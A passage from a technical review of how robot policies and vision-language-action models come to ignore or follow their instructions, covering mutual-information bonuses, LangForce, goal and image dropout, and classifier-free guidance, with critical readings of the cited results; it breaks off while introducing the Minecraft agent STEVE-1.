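Contrastive reinforcement learning can be erratic. Swaminathan and colleagues ran the ordinary contrastive method five times on PusherHard, with final success rates of 0.4%, 48.8%, 1.2%, 53.9% and 39.5%. Zheng and colleagues found that success on a simulated drawer task depended heavily on implementation details. A small image encoder reached 81%, while ResNet-18, a larger standard encoder, reached 28%, probably because it overfitted. Initializing the last layer's weights within 10⁻¹² of zero gave 82%, while initializing them within 10⁻⁴ gave 33%. They also needed layer normalization,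 random cropping of the images and a batch size of 2,048.

The chain rule may help explain why large batches help. Suppose the data come from 1,000 different-looking tables, each with a red and a blue block that the robot reaches for equally often. In a random batch of 256, few examples share a table, so matching tables alone lowers the loss from 5.5 nats to about 0.17. Using the action as well lowers it only to about 0.09. In a batch of 2,048, each example shares its table with about two others, so matching tables leaves a loss of about 0.99, and using the action lowers it to about 0.58. Using the action therefore lowers the loss five times as much in the larger batch, but the critic has to score 64 times as many pairings.

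Larger batches also contain more false negatives, goals that the loss treats as wrong even though they fit the example. GRIF draws its negatives from random trajectories, so two demonstrations of putting a spoon on a towel can serve as negatives for each other. The problem is worse if a batch includes several moments from one demonstration, because a whole trajectory shares a single instruction (*APT*, 2026). With unlimited data, the best critic would score both matching goals equally highly, and false negatives would only add noise. But a network trained on a small dataset can lower its loss by memorizing incidental differences between recordings.

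Different goals can also require the same action. "Pick up the red block" and "put the red block in the bowl" begin with the same reach, so a critic can tell them apart then only through irrelevant details of the motion. An actor trained on the critic's scores may learn to reach differently for the two goals, which makes it more sensitive to the goal without making it better at following it. Drawing negatives from the same scene would force the critic to use the action, but goals in the same scene are also the most likely to start with the same actions.

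## Rewarding mutual information between goals and actions

A contrastive critic can lower its loss by matching goals to scenes, which doesn't make the policy follow its goal. Some researchers have therefore included the conditional mutual information I(A; G | S) in the training objective, because it excludes whatever the scene reveals about the goal. In reinforcement learning, a reward also indicates which response to the goal is right, whereas in imitation learning only the demonstrations do, and they may never show the response to an unusual goal.

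### From mutual information to a bonus

The log-ratio log π(a | s, g) − log π(a | s) concerns a single action. Averaging it over the actions that the policy takes in state s under goal g gives a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(s, g) = Σₐ π(a | s, g) log [ π(a | s, g) / π(a | s) ]

D(s, g) is the distance between the goal-conditioned and the goal-free policy, and it is zero if the policy acts the same way with the goal as without it. Averaging D(s, g) over the states and goals that the policy encounters gives the mutual information I(A; G | S).

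Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, add this distance to the reward r at every step:

r′ = r + β·D(s, g)

A positive coefficient β rewards the agent for acting differently under different goals, and a negative one penalizes it. The bonus encourages the agent to move toward states where its actions depend on the goal. A second term in the training update, β times the gradient of D(s, g), changes how much the agent's actions depend on the goal in the current state.

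To compute the goal-free policy, they average the goal-conditioned policy over all goals, weighting each by how often training assigns it:

π(a | s) = Σ_g p(g) π(a | s, g)

Strictly, the mutual information requires the weights p(g | s), the frequency of each goal in state s. Using p(g) instead makes a large difference partway through an episode. Suppose training requests red and blue equally often, and the gripper is now close to the red block, in a state it reaches only when the goal is red. With p(g | s), the goal-free policy also reaches for red, so D is zero. With p(g), if the agent would turn back for blue when given that goal, the goal-free policy is an even split between the two actions, and D is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The version with p(g) can therefore exceed the limit H(G | S), and it comes closer to measuring what a mid-episode goal switch tests.

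### Signaling a goal and hiding it

In Strouse and colleagues' experiments, one agent, Alice, knows the goal, and a second agent, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. They wanted to train Alice alone so that she would later help or hinder Bob, not to repair a policy that ignored its goal.

In the first experiment, Alice moves on a five-by-five grid. The goal is the top left or top right corner, with a reward of +1 for reaching the correct corner and −1 for the wrong one. With β = 0.025, Alice goes left or right at once, so her first action reveals the goal. With β = −0.025, she goes straight up until she has to turn, which adds no steps to her route. With β = 0, her routes are a random mixture of the two. Bob takes about 30% longer to reach the goal when he learns from the Alice that hides it than from the one that signals it.

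All of these policies follow the goal, because the reward depends on it. The coefficient changed only how early Alice's actions depended on the goal. Her routes were equally short, so she could signal the goal without taking a longer one.

In the second experiment, Alice needed a key to open one of two doors. Each door had its own key, and picking it up revealed her goal. A master key opened both doors and so hid the goal, but getting it required a longer route. With β = −0.25, Alice learned to take the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob then reached the door first or at the same time in far fewer than half of the episodes. With β = 0 or β = 0.25, she always took the shortest route, and Bob beat or tied her almost every time. The positive coefficient made no visible difference here because the shortest route already revealed the goal.

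Other researchers have used only the penalty. According to Strouse and colleagues, *Distral* (2017) kept the policies for different goals close to a shared policy so that what the agent learned for one goal would transfer to others. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) penalizes dependence on the goal to aid exploration. Such a penalty encourages an agent to use its goal only where it must, as Alice does where she has to turn, and those points are natural places to explore.

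These aims are compatible with following goals as long as the reward outweighs the penalty, so more mutual information isn't better in itself.

### Why the bonus needs a reward

Take the two-block scene with red and blue requested equally often, and let q be the probability that the policy reaches for the named block, whichever it is. Then

I(A; G | S) = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The mutual information is 0.53 bits for both q = 0.9 and q = 0.1. The formula is symmetric around q = 0.5, so training on mutual information alone pushes a slightly obedient policy toward full obedience and a slightly disobedient one toward full disobedience.

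A reward breaks the symmetry. If the policy receives +1 for the named block and −1 for the other, its average reward is 2q − 1, and the slope of the combined objective with respect to q is

2 + β log₂ [ q / (1 − q) ]

At q = 0.1 the slope is 2 − 3.17β, which is positive only if β is below 0.63. Above that, the bonus for being consistently wrong outweighs the reward for being right. At q = 0.4 the threshold is about 3.4, so a policy that starts out badly wrong is most at risk.

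Wu (2021), in *Reinforced Natural Language Interfaces via Entropy Decomposition*, found a similar pattern in a game for two networks. Both see the same two objects, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker describes it in words, and the listener has to pick it out. The description serves as the goal, and the bonus measures how much each word changes the listener's choice. Training with both the bonus and the game's reward worked best, while training with the bonus alone worked worst, below training the speaker only on descriptions written by people. Wu explains that mutual information is high whenever a message influences the listener, even if it makes the listener choose wrongly.

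After training on 270 human descriptions, the speaker could name an object's color but not its location, and more descriptions didn't help. Training with the bonus led it to include the location in its messages as well. The parallel with robot policies is loose because Wu used the bonus to train the speaker, whereas a policy that ignores its goal corresponds to the listener.

### Linking instructions to skills

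In imitation learning, one way to use mutual information is to put a small set of discrete skills between the instruction and the action. Ju, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Mutual Information for Language Conditioned Skill Discovery on Imitation Learning*, train an encoder that maps the state and the instruction ℓ to a skill z from a fixed list. A diffusion policy then receives the state and the skill but not the instruction. Their objective is the sum I(z; ℓ) + I(z; ℓ | s), and the second term expands to

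I(z; ℓ | s) = H(z | s) − H(z | s, ℓ)

The mutual information between skill and instruction, given the state, is high if many skills are possible in a state and the instruction determines which one applies. However, the implementation raises the skill entropy H(z) instead of H(z | s), by resetting skills that the encoder rarely selects. The paper justifies this by assuming that skills are mostly independent of the state. A vision shortcut violates that assumption. If ten scenes each have one task and each task has its own skill, H(z) is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits but H(z | s) is zero, and the encoder can choose the right skill without using the instruction.

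Ju and colleagues tested the method on LORel, a simulated arm with a drawer and a faucet, and compared it with the same diffusion policy conditioned directly on the instruction. With the objects' positions as input, success rose from 26.5% to 50.2% on instructions with unfamiliar verbs and from 24.5% to 29.3% on instructions with unfamiliar nouns. With camera images, it rose from 23.1% to 30.4% for verbs and from 26.8% to 27.5% for nouns. These instructions appear to be new wordings of known tasks, so they test whether the policy can handle new language rather than new goals. On six tasks from another benchmark, CALVIN, the skills brought no gain. The policy that used them succeeded 35.6% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the directly conditioned policy. Ju and colleagues suggest that the small dataset of 1,216 trajectories explains this result.

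### LangForce's two branches

Lian and colleagues designed LangForce to learn from demonstrations while increasing the log-ratio between a language-conditioned policy and a vision-only one. They motivate it with three pilot studies of VLAs trained without instructions. In two of them, on LIBERO and RoboCasa, the scene alone was nearly sufficient for many tasks. In the third, on Bridge and Fractal, two large collections of real demonstrations, the training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them.

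The gap between these losses suggests that the standard model used its instructions, though Lian and colleagues call the losses comparable. Both models saw the same images, so a standard model that ignored its instructions should also have ended up near 0.13. They then tested the model trained without instructions on SimplerEnv, a simulator with tasks similar to those in Bridge, and it succeeded in almost no trials. They describe this as the key evidence for the vision shortcut. It shows that a policy trained without instructions fails in scenes that look unfamiliar, but it doesn't show whether the standard model ignores its instructions. The standard model succeeded in 55.2% of trials.

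LangForce adds 64 learned vectors, called latent action queries, to the inputs of a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The action expert receives only the model's outputs at these 64 positions, so everything that influences the action has to pass through them. The model processes its inputs in order, and each position can draw only on earlier ones. Moving the queries therefore changes what they can contain. Training uses two orders with the same weights:

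- **Prior branch:** image, queries, instruction. The queries depend only on the image, and the action expert learns the goal-free policy from them.
- **Posterior branch:** image, instruction, queries. The queries depend on both, and the action expert learns the goal-conditioned policy.

Each branch has a flow-matching loss for predicting the demonstrated actions. A third term, L_LLR, stands for the log-likelihood ratio, and the total loss is

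L = (1 − λ)·L_post + λ·L_prior − β·L_LLR

with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1. The gradient of L_prior stops at the action expert, so learning to predict actions from the image alone doesn't alter the vision-language model. At run time only the posterior branch operates, which means that LangForce makes the policy no slower. Training requires both branches, but they can share the processing of the image, and Lian and colleagues expect the extra time to be marginal.

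### Does the loss match the derivation?

The derivation uses the Bayes' rule form of the log-ratio,

log p(ℓ | v, a) − log p(ℓ | v)

where v is the image and ℓ is the instruction. Lian and colleagues implement it as

L_LLR = log p(ℓ | v, Q_prior) − sg[ log p(ℓ | v) ]

where Q_prior stands for the query outputs in the prior branch and sg blocks the gradient. They reason that the queries contain information about the action, so they can take its place.

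The prior branch's queries, however, come before the instruction, so they depend only on the image and add no information about the instruction beyond what the image provides. With perfect predictors, p(ℓ | v, Q_prior) equals p(ℓ | v), and L_LLR is zero whatever the policy does. The formula includes neither the demonstrated action nor the posterior branch. Because sg blocks the gradient of the second term, the remaining term trains the model to predict the instruction from the image, which is the association that a vision shortcut relies on.

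Using the posterior branch's queries wouldn't solve the problem, because they come after the instruction and could copy it. The first term would then be high even if the action didn't depend on the instruction. A loss that followed the derivation would have to measure how well the instruction can be predicted from the image and an action.

As a control, Lian and colleagues trained the standard VLA with an added loss for predicting the instruction from the image. It reached 56.9% on SimplerEnv, barely above the original 55.2%, and they say such a loss can strengthen the vision shortcut. As written, L_LLR trains almost the same prediction, although the control had neither queries nor a prior branch. The two seem to differ in practice. In one example, the control model responded to a question about language models with a command to pick up the broccoli, while LangForce's model gave a normal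 explanation. Either the training code differs from the equation, or the benefit has another cause. For example, predicting the instruction through the queries may train them to summarize the parts of the image that matter for the task.

Another measurement was meant to show that LangForce preserves uncertainty about the instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, the instruction's negative log-likelihood given the image was 9.47 nats per token (a word or part of a word) for LangForce and 8.51 for the standard VLA. But LIBERO-Goal has only ten instructions, so a model that knew the list and gave each one equal probability would score ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats for the whole instruction. Both figures mostly reflect how badly the models predict the text and reveal very little about H(G | S).

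Xu and colleagues' BayesVLA uses a similar decomposition but trains in two stages. According to Lian and colleagues, the first stage learns a prior from images and actions, and the second freezes that prior and trains a language-conditioned posterior. Freezing keeps the second stage from strengthening the prior, much as LangForce's blocked gradient keeps the prior's action loss from updating the vision-language model. LangForce has the practical advantage of needing only one training stage, but the data still limits both methods.

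### How much LangForce improves

On SimplerEnv, LangForce raised average success over four tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. The ablations divide this gain among its parts:

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard VLA | 55.2 |
| Queries only | 57.5 |
| Queries and both branches, no log-ratio term (β = 0) | 61.3 |
| Log-ratio term, no action loss on the prior branch (λ = 0) | 63.3 |
| Full LangForce | 66.5 |

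The log-ratio term accounts for 5.2 of the 11.3 points, and the queries and second branch account for the other 6.1. The result also depends on the coefficient β. Average success was 65.5% with β = 0.2 but 61.6% with β = 0.3, about the same as without the term.

The starting figure of 55.2% is less certain than the others. Lian and colleagues took their baselines from earlier publications and ran LangForce 480 times per task. The standard VLA's scores on the four tasks (87.5%, 50.0%, 29.2% and 54.2%) are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 trials per task. If so, the uncertainty on the starting figure is nearly 5 points. The 9-point gain over the queries-only version is a safer estimate.

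Some figures in the paper's text also differ from each other or from the tables. The improvement on SimplerEnv is 11.3 points in the abstract but 8.8 in the list of contributions. The full method's average is 63.5% in the discussion of the ablations but 66.5% in the tables, and its gain on placing an eggplant in a basket is 15 points in the text but 25 in the table. The tables are probably right, since the 66.5% average is consistent across them.

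LangForce's higher success on SimplerEnv doesn't establish that it follows its goal more reliably. The four tasks involve different objects, such as a spoon and a towel or a carrot and a plate, and no scene was tested with more than one instruction. LangForce may have improved because it handles the simulator's unfamiliar images better.

The RoboCasa results raise the same doubt. LangForce raised average success over 24 tasks from 47.8% to 52.6%, but the VLA trained without instructions came close to 47.8%. The largest gain was on putting a bottle in a cabinet, where success rose from 46% with the standard VLA to 72% with LangForce. The VLA trained without instructions reached 70% on that task, so language can't explain most of the gain. The paper's explanation fits much better on moving an object from a placemat to a bowl, where LangForce succeeded in 62% of trials, the standard VLA in 44%,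 and the VLA trained without instructions in 32%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the instruction is indispensable, success rose from 97.4% to 99.4% with the usual instructions.

Lian and colleagues also trained a real arm to put blocks into a box, with 100 demonstrations each for green, blue and yellow. Several colors were on the table during these demonstrations, so the instruction mattered. When asked for a red block, a color absent from the demonstrations, the standard VLA succeeded in 2 of 30 trials and LangForce in 9. π0.5, which has neither the queries nor the log-ratio term, succeeded in 7. With familiar colors, LangForce and π0.5 both succeeded in 25 trials and the standard VLA in 21. LangForce's improvement over the standard VLA on red is encouraging, but it is small enough that luck could account for part of it, and LangForce still failed in 70% of those trials. It is also unclear whether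 other blocks were on the table when the robot was asked for a single red block. If not, it could have succeeded without distinguishing red from the other colors.

In a test with more trials and four vegetables in one scene, LangForce put the named vegetable in a basket in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the standard VLA. If all four vegetables were present, a policy that ignored the instruction would have succeeded in at most about a quarter of the trials, so the standard VLA must already have followed most instructions. The experimenters reported only success rates, not grounding rates, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the right vegetable and how much from grasping it.

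### High scores for the wrong behavior

Chen and colleagues used mutual information as a measurement, not as a training bonus, and describe two ways a high score misled them. In one, different instructions led the policy to different actions that were all wrong, such as an arm that swings left for one object and right for another without reaching either. They attribute part of the score in such cases to noisy variation. Random variation that is the same under every instruction should cancel out, because the calculation subtracts H(A | S, G), but an estimate from a limited number of samples can still include some of it.

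The second failure is confident error, in which the instruction sharply narrows the policy's actions to the wrong ones. The two-block policy that swaps red and blue is the extreme case.

Chen and colleagues propose dividing the score by the total uncertainty about the action:

I(A; G | S) / H(A | S)

Dividing the mutual information by the total uncertainty discounts states where the policy's actions vary widely whatever the instruction. It doesn't penalize confident errors, because the swapping policy has 1 bit of mutual information and 1 bit of total uncertainty, so it receives the highest possible score of 1. The ratio is also awkward for robot actions, which are continuous. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be zero or negative, and it depends on the quantity's units, so measuring movements in millimeters instead of meters would change the score.

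These failures are especially important when developers use mutual information in imitation training. If they compute it from the recorded pairings of scene and instruction, the limit H(G | S) still applies. They could avoid this limit by computing the bonus for swapped instructions, as Strouse and colleagues do when they average over all goals. This requires only the policy's own action probabilities. But at a table where every demonstration reaches for red, the bonus for "blue" would be just as high for knocking over the red block as for picking up the blue one. Strouse and colleagues' reward of −1 for the wrong corner ruled out such responses. An imitation-trained policy would instead need demonstrations of reaching for blue at other tables, and would have to generalize from them to this one.

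## Goal dropout and observation dropout

LangForce trains a goal-free policy alongside a goal-conditioned one by changing where its queries stand relative to the instruction. Goal dropout produces the same pair of policies more simply. In each training example, with probability p, the training code replaces the goal with a null token ∅, a fixed input that stands for "no goal". For a policy that learns by imitation, the loss becomes

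L = (1 − p)·E[−log π(a | s, g)] + p·E[−log π(a | s, ∅)]

where E is the average over the training data. The first term trains the goal-conditioned policy. In the second term, the same token takes the place of every goal, so the network's best prediction is the goal-free policy π(a | s).

A robot that has no goal yet can explore with the goal-free policy, and developers can train on recordings that lack goal labels. One network can also provide both the goal-conditioned and goal-free predictions for classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between them at run time. None of these uses requires dropout itself to increase the policy's dependence on its goal, and there are reasons to expect dropout to reduce it.

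### What the masked examples teach

Suppose that one network uses the goal whenever it receives one and another never uses it. The lowest loss that the first can reach is (1 − p)·H(A | S, G) + p·H(A | S), while the second can reach H(A | S). The difference between them is

(1 − p)·I(A; G | S)

so dropout shrinks the reward for using the goal. In the two-block scene, the reward falls from 0.29 bits to 0.26 when p = 0.1 and to 0.14 when p = 0.5.

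A real network computes the goal-conditioned and unconditional policies with mostly the same weights, and every masked example trains those weights to find the right action from the state alone. If all the demonstrations at a table reach for the red block, the instruction "red" and the null token have the same correct action. The simplest solution is then to compute the same function for both, which is the vision shortcut. With enough capacity and data, masking wouldn't cause this problem, because the null token is a separate input and the best goal-conditioned policy is the same for any masking probability p below 1.

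The masked examples should do less harm where the same scene occurs with several goals. In those scenes, the goal-free policy has to spread its probability over several actions while the goal-conditioned policy has to concentrate on one, so the network can't treat a masked goal and a real goal alike. If this is right, the harm from goal dropout depends on H(G | S), the entropy of the goal given the scene.

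### Navigation and play data

Sridhar, Shah and colleagues (2023) used data of this more favorable kind to train *NoMaD*, an early robot policy with goal dropout. The policy controls mobile robots and learned from more than 100 hours of driving. It receives recent camera images and, optionally, a picture of its destination. An encoder turns the destination picture and the current image into a single goal token, and a transformer combines this token with encodings of the recent images. In half of the training examples (p = 0.5), an attention mask hid the goal by stopping the transformer from reading the goal token.

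A diffusion model then generates the actions, so the policy can represent several distinct options when the goal is masked. At a junction, the goal-free policy should give high probability to turning left and to turning right, but not to driving into the wall between them. A policy that predicts a single action would learn the average of the two turns and hit the wall. In the published examples, NoMaD's goal-free predictions at such a point split into two branches, and each of two goal images narrowed them to one branch. This amounts to a goal swap with the observation held fixed, although the evidence is a few illustrations.

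When exploring unfamiliar environments, NoMaD succeeded in 98% of trials with an average of 0.2 collisions. The best earlier system, which used a much larger model to generate images of possible subgoals, succeeded in 77% with 1.7 collisions. In environments the robot had already explored, both systems reached the destination shown in the goal image 90% of the time. The robot follows a series of intermediate images to get there, so its goal input changes repeatedly, but always along one planned route.

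Sridhar and colleagues also compared NoMaD with two specialized policies. It matched a goal-free diffusion policy at exploration (98%) and ViNT, an earlier goal-conditioned policy, at reaching goals (92%). They conclude that one network can do both well. The comparison with ViNT doesn't isolate any performance lost to dropout, however, because ViNT predicts single actions and NoMaD generates them by diffusion. The paper lacks a comparison with an otherwise identical diffusion policy that always receives its goal.

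One of their baselines suggests that goal masking can greatly reduce performance. When they added it to ViNT, the model reached its goal in only 30% of trials. They attribute its failures to the difficulty of representing several possible actions. This fits the junction example, where masked training would teach ViNT the average of the two turns. The published ViNT came from a different training run, so masking may not explain all of the difference between the two models.

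A cleaner comparison comes from Reuss, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Goal-Conditioned Imitation Learning using Score-based Diffusion Policies*. Their policy, BESO, learns from play data, which people record by operating a robot freely without an assigned task. Hindsight relabeling supplies the goals. They trained one version normally and another with p = 0.1, and applied guidance to the second at run time. Two scores separate skill from obedience. One gives credit for any task in the environment that the robot completes, and the other counts only the tasks that the goal specified. The averages over ten training runs were:

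| Version of BESO | Kitchen: any task (max. 4) | Kitchen: requested tasks | Block-pushing: any target (max. 1) | Block-pushing: requested targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 3.98 | 3.75 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Goal dropout and guidance | 3.98 | 3.47 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

With dropout and guidance together, the robot completed as many tasks as before, but more of them were unrequested. In the kitchen, the number of unrequested tasks per run rose from 0.23 to 0.51.

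Guidance probably did not cause the goal-conditioned policy's modest drop in performance. Reuss and colleagues tuned the guidance scale ω for each environment, choosing 1.25 in the kitchen and 2 for pushing blocks. If they also tried ω = 1, which turns guidance off, then the policy did no better without it. Setting ω to 0 gave the goal-free policy, which completed many tasks but few of the requested ones. Dropout thus produced both intended policies, but made the goal-conditioned one modestly worse.

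### Language dropout on π0.5

LIBERO is a much less favorable case, because in most of its suites the scene determines the task. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with random language dropout and used the resulting network for both halves of guidance. They then ran goal swaps on two suites of LIBERO-CF and compared the results with those of the official LIBERO version of π0.5 without guidance:

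| Share of trials (%) | Official π0.5 | Language dropout and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial: touched the named object | 39.3 | 9.5 |
| CF-Spatial: touched the usual object | 61.3 | 89.3 |
| CF-Spatial: completed the instructed task | 24.4 | 3.7 |
| CF-Spatial: completed the usual task | 56.9 | 86.5 |
| CF-Long: touched the named object | 51.6 | 34.0 |
| CF-Long: touched the usual object | 58.4 | 83.1 |
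| CF-Long: completed the instructed task | 15.8 | 2.7 |
| CF-Long: completed the usual task | 50.4 | 71.3 |

The robot had become less responsive to instructions but no clumsier, since it completed the usual task far more often than before. Fang and colleagues explain that language dropout weakens the instruction's influence and pushes the policy toward behavior dominated by vision.

Guidance alone can't account for the drop, because the same kind of guidance raised the official π0.5's grounding rate on CF-Spatial to 52.0%. More likely, dropout shrank the difference between the policy's predictions with and without the instruction, which is the difference that guidance amplifies. If the two predictions are identical, guidance has no effect. The official π0.5 still depended on having an instruction to some extent, since it did worse on LIBERO-Spatial without one. Dropout reduces this form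 of dependence by training the policy to perform the usual task without an instruction.

This is the most direct evidence on whether goal dropout strengthens a policy's dependence on its goal, and it comes from one study of one model. Fang and colleagues also left two useful controls out of the comparison, the dropout-trained policy without guidance and a policy fine-tuned in the same way with p = 0. Some of the drop could therefore come from differences between their fine-tuning and the official version's. Their description of the test also gives no dropout rate, which could matter a great deal.

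Recent VLAs drop the instruction at fairly low rates. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) uses a rate of 0.2 to fine-tune another VLA, FLOWER, and relies on guidance to strengthen instruction following at run time. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) omits the instruction from only 5% of training examples, and on those examples it trains the model only to predict future camera images. The model is never directly trained to choose actions without an instruction, so it might avoid some of the harm that Fang and colleagues found. However, the shared weights still learn to predict what happens next from the scene alone, which in a scene with one task includes predicting which object the robot will move.

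### Hiding the image instead

If masking an input teaches a network to manage without it, masking the image should teach the network to use the instruction. On examples without an image, the benefit of using the goal is I(A; G), which is not limited by H(G | S). For example, in a dataset of ten equally common scenes with one task each, the instruction adds no information about the action when the image is present, but it can provide up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits when the image is masked.

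How much an instruction reveals about the correct action without images depends on its wording. A robot can't determine where to reach from "pick up the red block" without seeing the block. If the red block is on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half, the direction of the first movement doesn't reveal which color the instruction named. "Move left" does determine the direction, so training without images is better suited to teaching words for motions than names of objects.

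Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, use this approach to pretrain a VLA. They first tested how easily an image can override an instruction. They trained a VLA with one billion parameters on short movements with instructions such as "transport the object horizontally to the left". Then they kept the instruction and the robot's state fixed and changed the image, the reverse of a goal swap. Each condition had 100 cases:

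| Image | Moved in the instructed direction (%) |
|---|---|
| The one recorded with the instruction | 98 |
| Masked | 63 |
| Another image from the same scene | 66 |
| An image from a movement in the opposite direction | 35 |

Chance is 50%, so with a conflicting image the policy went the wrong way more often than not. The result for the masked image is harder to interpret, because the policy was never trained with the image missing. Some conflicts are also ambiguous. If the instruction is to "move upward to approach the target" and the new image shows the target below the gripper, no movement satisfies the whole instruction. Still, the instruction states the direction explicitly, and the policy often followed the image instead.

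Lin and colleagues built training data without images from 9,560 demonstrations in DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings. A vision-language model cut the demonstrations into short segments and described each one by type of motion, direction, and sometimes whether the gripper held an object. The descriptions left out what the objects were and how they looked. Human annotators checked 56,899 segments and kept 33,116, which averaged 46 frames. In pretraining, the policy predicts each segment's actions from its description and the robot's state, with the image masked. Developers then fine-tune the policy on ordinary demonstrations with images, so the method adds no computation at run time.

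The comparison policies had no such pretraining, or used the same segments with their images restored. A further version mixed the segments with and without images, which comes closest to observation dropout in the usual sense. Lin and colleagues tested all four on LIBERO, on another simulated benchmark called MetaWorld, and on a real arm with 20 trials per task. The success rates, in percent, were:

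| Pretraining | MetaWorld | LIBERO | Press a button | Shelve a book | Place a drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 15 | 40 |
| With images | 79.8 | 94.4 | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| Without images | 83.0 | 95.3 | 85 | 65 | 95 |
| Mixed | 87.5 | 95.8 | 75 | 85 | 90 |

In simulation, most of the improvement came from pretraining on the segments, with or without masked images. Masking the images added 3.2 points on MetaWorld and 0.9 on LIBERO. Both are standard tests with the usual pairings of scene and instruction, so these gains may not reflect greater dependence on the goal. Lin and colleagues also tried the method on a second VLA, StarVLA, and its success rate on MetaWorld rose from 58.4% to 69.9%. That comparison didn't include a version pretrained with images, so it is unclear whether masking them helped.

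The real-arm results are much stronger evidence. The instruction named one of four buttons, one of three shelf positions or one cell of a three-by-three grid, and the starting scene was the same whatever the target. In the drink task, the experimenters tested four grid cells five times each, so a policy that always chose the same cell would have succeeded in at most five of the 20 trials. The policy pretrained without images succeeded in 19 and the one pretrained with images in 11. The button task is less strict, because a trial counted as a success even if the robot pressed other buttons before the right one.

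Lin and colleagues didn't report grounding rates for these tasks, so some of the gain may come from better motor control. The targets also differed only in location. Pretraining on words such as "left" and "forward" could plausibly help a policy reach the correct grid cell without helping it choose the ketchup over the milk.

They repeated the button and drink tasks with noise added to the camera images, and conclude that pretraining without images makes a policy more robust. With the noise, the policy pretrained without images had an average success rate of 67.5%, compared with 42.5% for the one pretrained with images. But the noise lowered its success rate by 22.5 points and the other policy's by only 10, so its lead shrank from 37.5 points to 25.

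Lin and colleagues also checked whether the pretrained policy follows directions before fine-tuning. With the image masked, it moved in the instructed direction in 99% of cases, and in 95% when they also replaced the robot's state with one from a movement in the opposite direction. But at this stage there was no image to compete with the instruction. Fine-tuning brings the images back, and where each scene has only one task, it again doesn't require the policy to use the instruction. Repeating the conflicting-image test on the fine-tuned policies would measure how much of the dependence on language remains.

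## Classifier-free guidance on the goal

Classifier-free guidance works on a policy after training. Each time the policy chooses an action, it makes two predictions from the same observation, one with the goal and one without, and guidance exaggerates the difference between them. Developers of image generators use the method to make pictures match their captions more closely. If a policy barely uses its goal, the difference is small but may still point in the right direction, and guidance can enlarge it without new demonstrations.

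### From Bayes' rule to a run-time formula

By Bayes' rule, a goal-conditioned policy is proportional to the goal-free policy times the probability that an observer would guess the goal from the action:

π(a | s, g) ∝ π(a | s) · p(g | s, a)

To give the goal more weight, guidance raises the second factor to a power ω, the guidance scale:

π_ω(a | s, g) ∝ π(a | s) · p(g | s, a)^ω

A separately trained classifier could supply p(g | s, a), and earlier guidance methods used one. The classifier is unnecessary because p(g | s, a) is itself proportional to π(a | s, g) / π(a | s). Substituting this ratio gives

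π_ω(a | s, g) ∝ π(a | s, g) · [π(a | s, g) / π(a | s)]^(ω − 1)

Setting ω = 1 leaves the policy unchanged, and ω = 0 removes its dependence on the goal. Values above 1 shift the policy toward actions that the goal makes more likely.

Suppose a policy is asked for the blue block and reaches for blue 30% of the time and for red 70%, while the goal-free policy reaches for blue 5% of the time and for red 95%. The ratio of the first policy's probability to the second's is 0.30/0.05 = 6 for blue and 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74 for red. With ω = 2, the weights become 0.30 × 6 = 1.8 and 0.70 × 0.74 ≈ 0.52, so the guided policy reaches for blue 78% of the time. With ω = 3, it does so 97% of the time.

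Policies that generate actions from noise don't output such probabilities, so guidance acts on the direction they predict at each denoising step. Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and for flow matching the rule becomes

v_ω = v_free + ω(v_goal − v_free)

where v_goal and v_free are the predicted directions with and without the goal. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ACG*, write the same rule as (1 + λ)v_goal − λv_free, so their λ equals ω − 1. Following these directions samples from the guided policy only approximately, because multiplying two distributions and then adding noise doesn't give the same result as adding noise to each and then multiplying.

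### Guiding finished actions

A simpler version lets both predictions run to completion and combines the finished actions:

a = a_free + ω(a_goal − a_free)

Classifier-free guidance also works for policies like OpenVLA-OFT that predict an action chunk directly, but it extrapolates along a straight line, so it can produce an action no demonstrator would have taken.

Suppose the gripper moves along a line with the red block at +1 and the blue block at −1. The goal-free prediction is 0.9. Under the instruction "blue", the prediction is 0.2, so the instruction moves the gripper toward blue but leaves it on red's side of the middle. Guidance then gives:

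| ω | Guided action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | −0.15 |
| 3 | −1.2 |

At ω = 1.5, the gripper ends up slightly on blue's side, and the policy may choose blue when it next looks at the scene. At ω = 3, the gripper goes past the blue block. A scale of about 2.7 would land on it, but this value depends on how strongly the policy already responds to the goal. If the policy fully obeyed, with a_goal = −1, ω = 1.5 would send the gripper to −1.95, so a fixed scale that corrects a weak response will cause overshoot when the response is already strong.

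For policies that start from noise, both predictions should use the same noise. Otherwise, their difference includes random variation, which guidance would also amplify.

### Early uses in games

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) applied guidance to a Minecraft agent in *STEVE-1*. They started from VPT, a model trained to imitate players from 70,000 hours of gameplay video, and gave it a goal input by adding a linear function of the goal's embedding to its image features. In FiLM's terms, this is a shift with no scaling. They fine-tuned the model with a form of hindsight relabeling that puts several goals into one training sequence, each taken from a later moment of the recording. The goal therefore changed partway through a sequence, but the recorded player always went on to reach the new goal, so the data never included two goals pursued from the same state.

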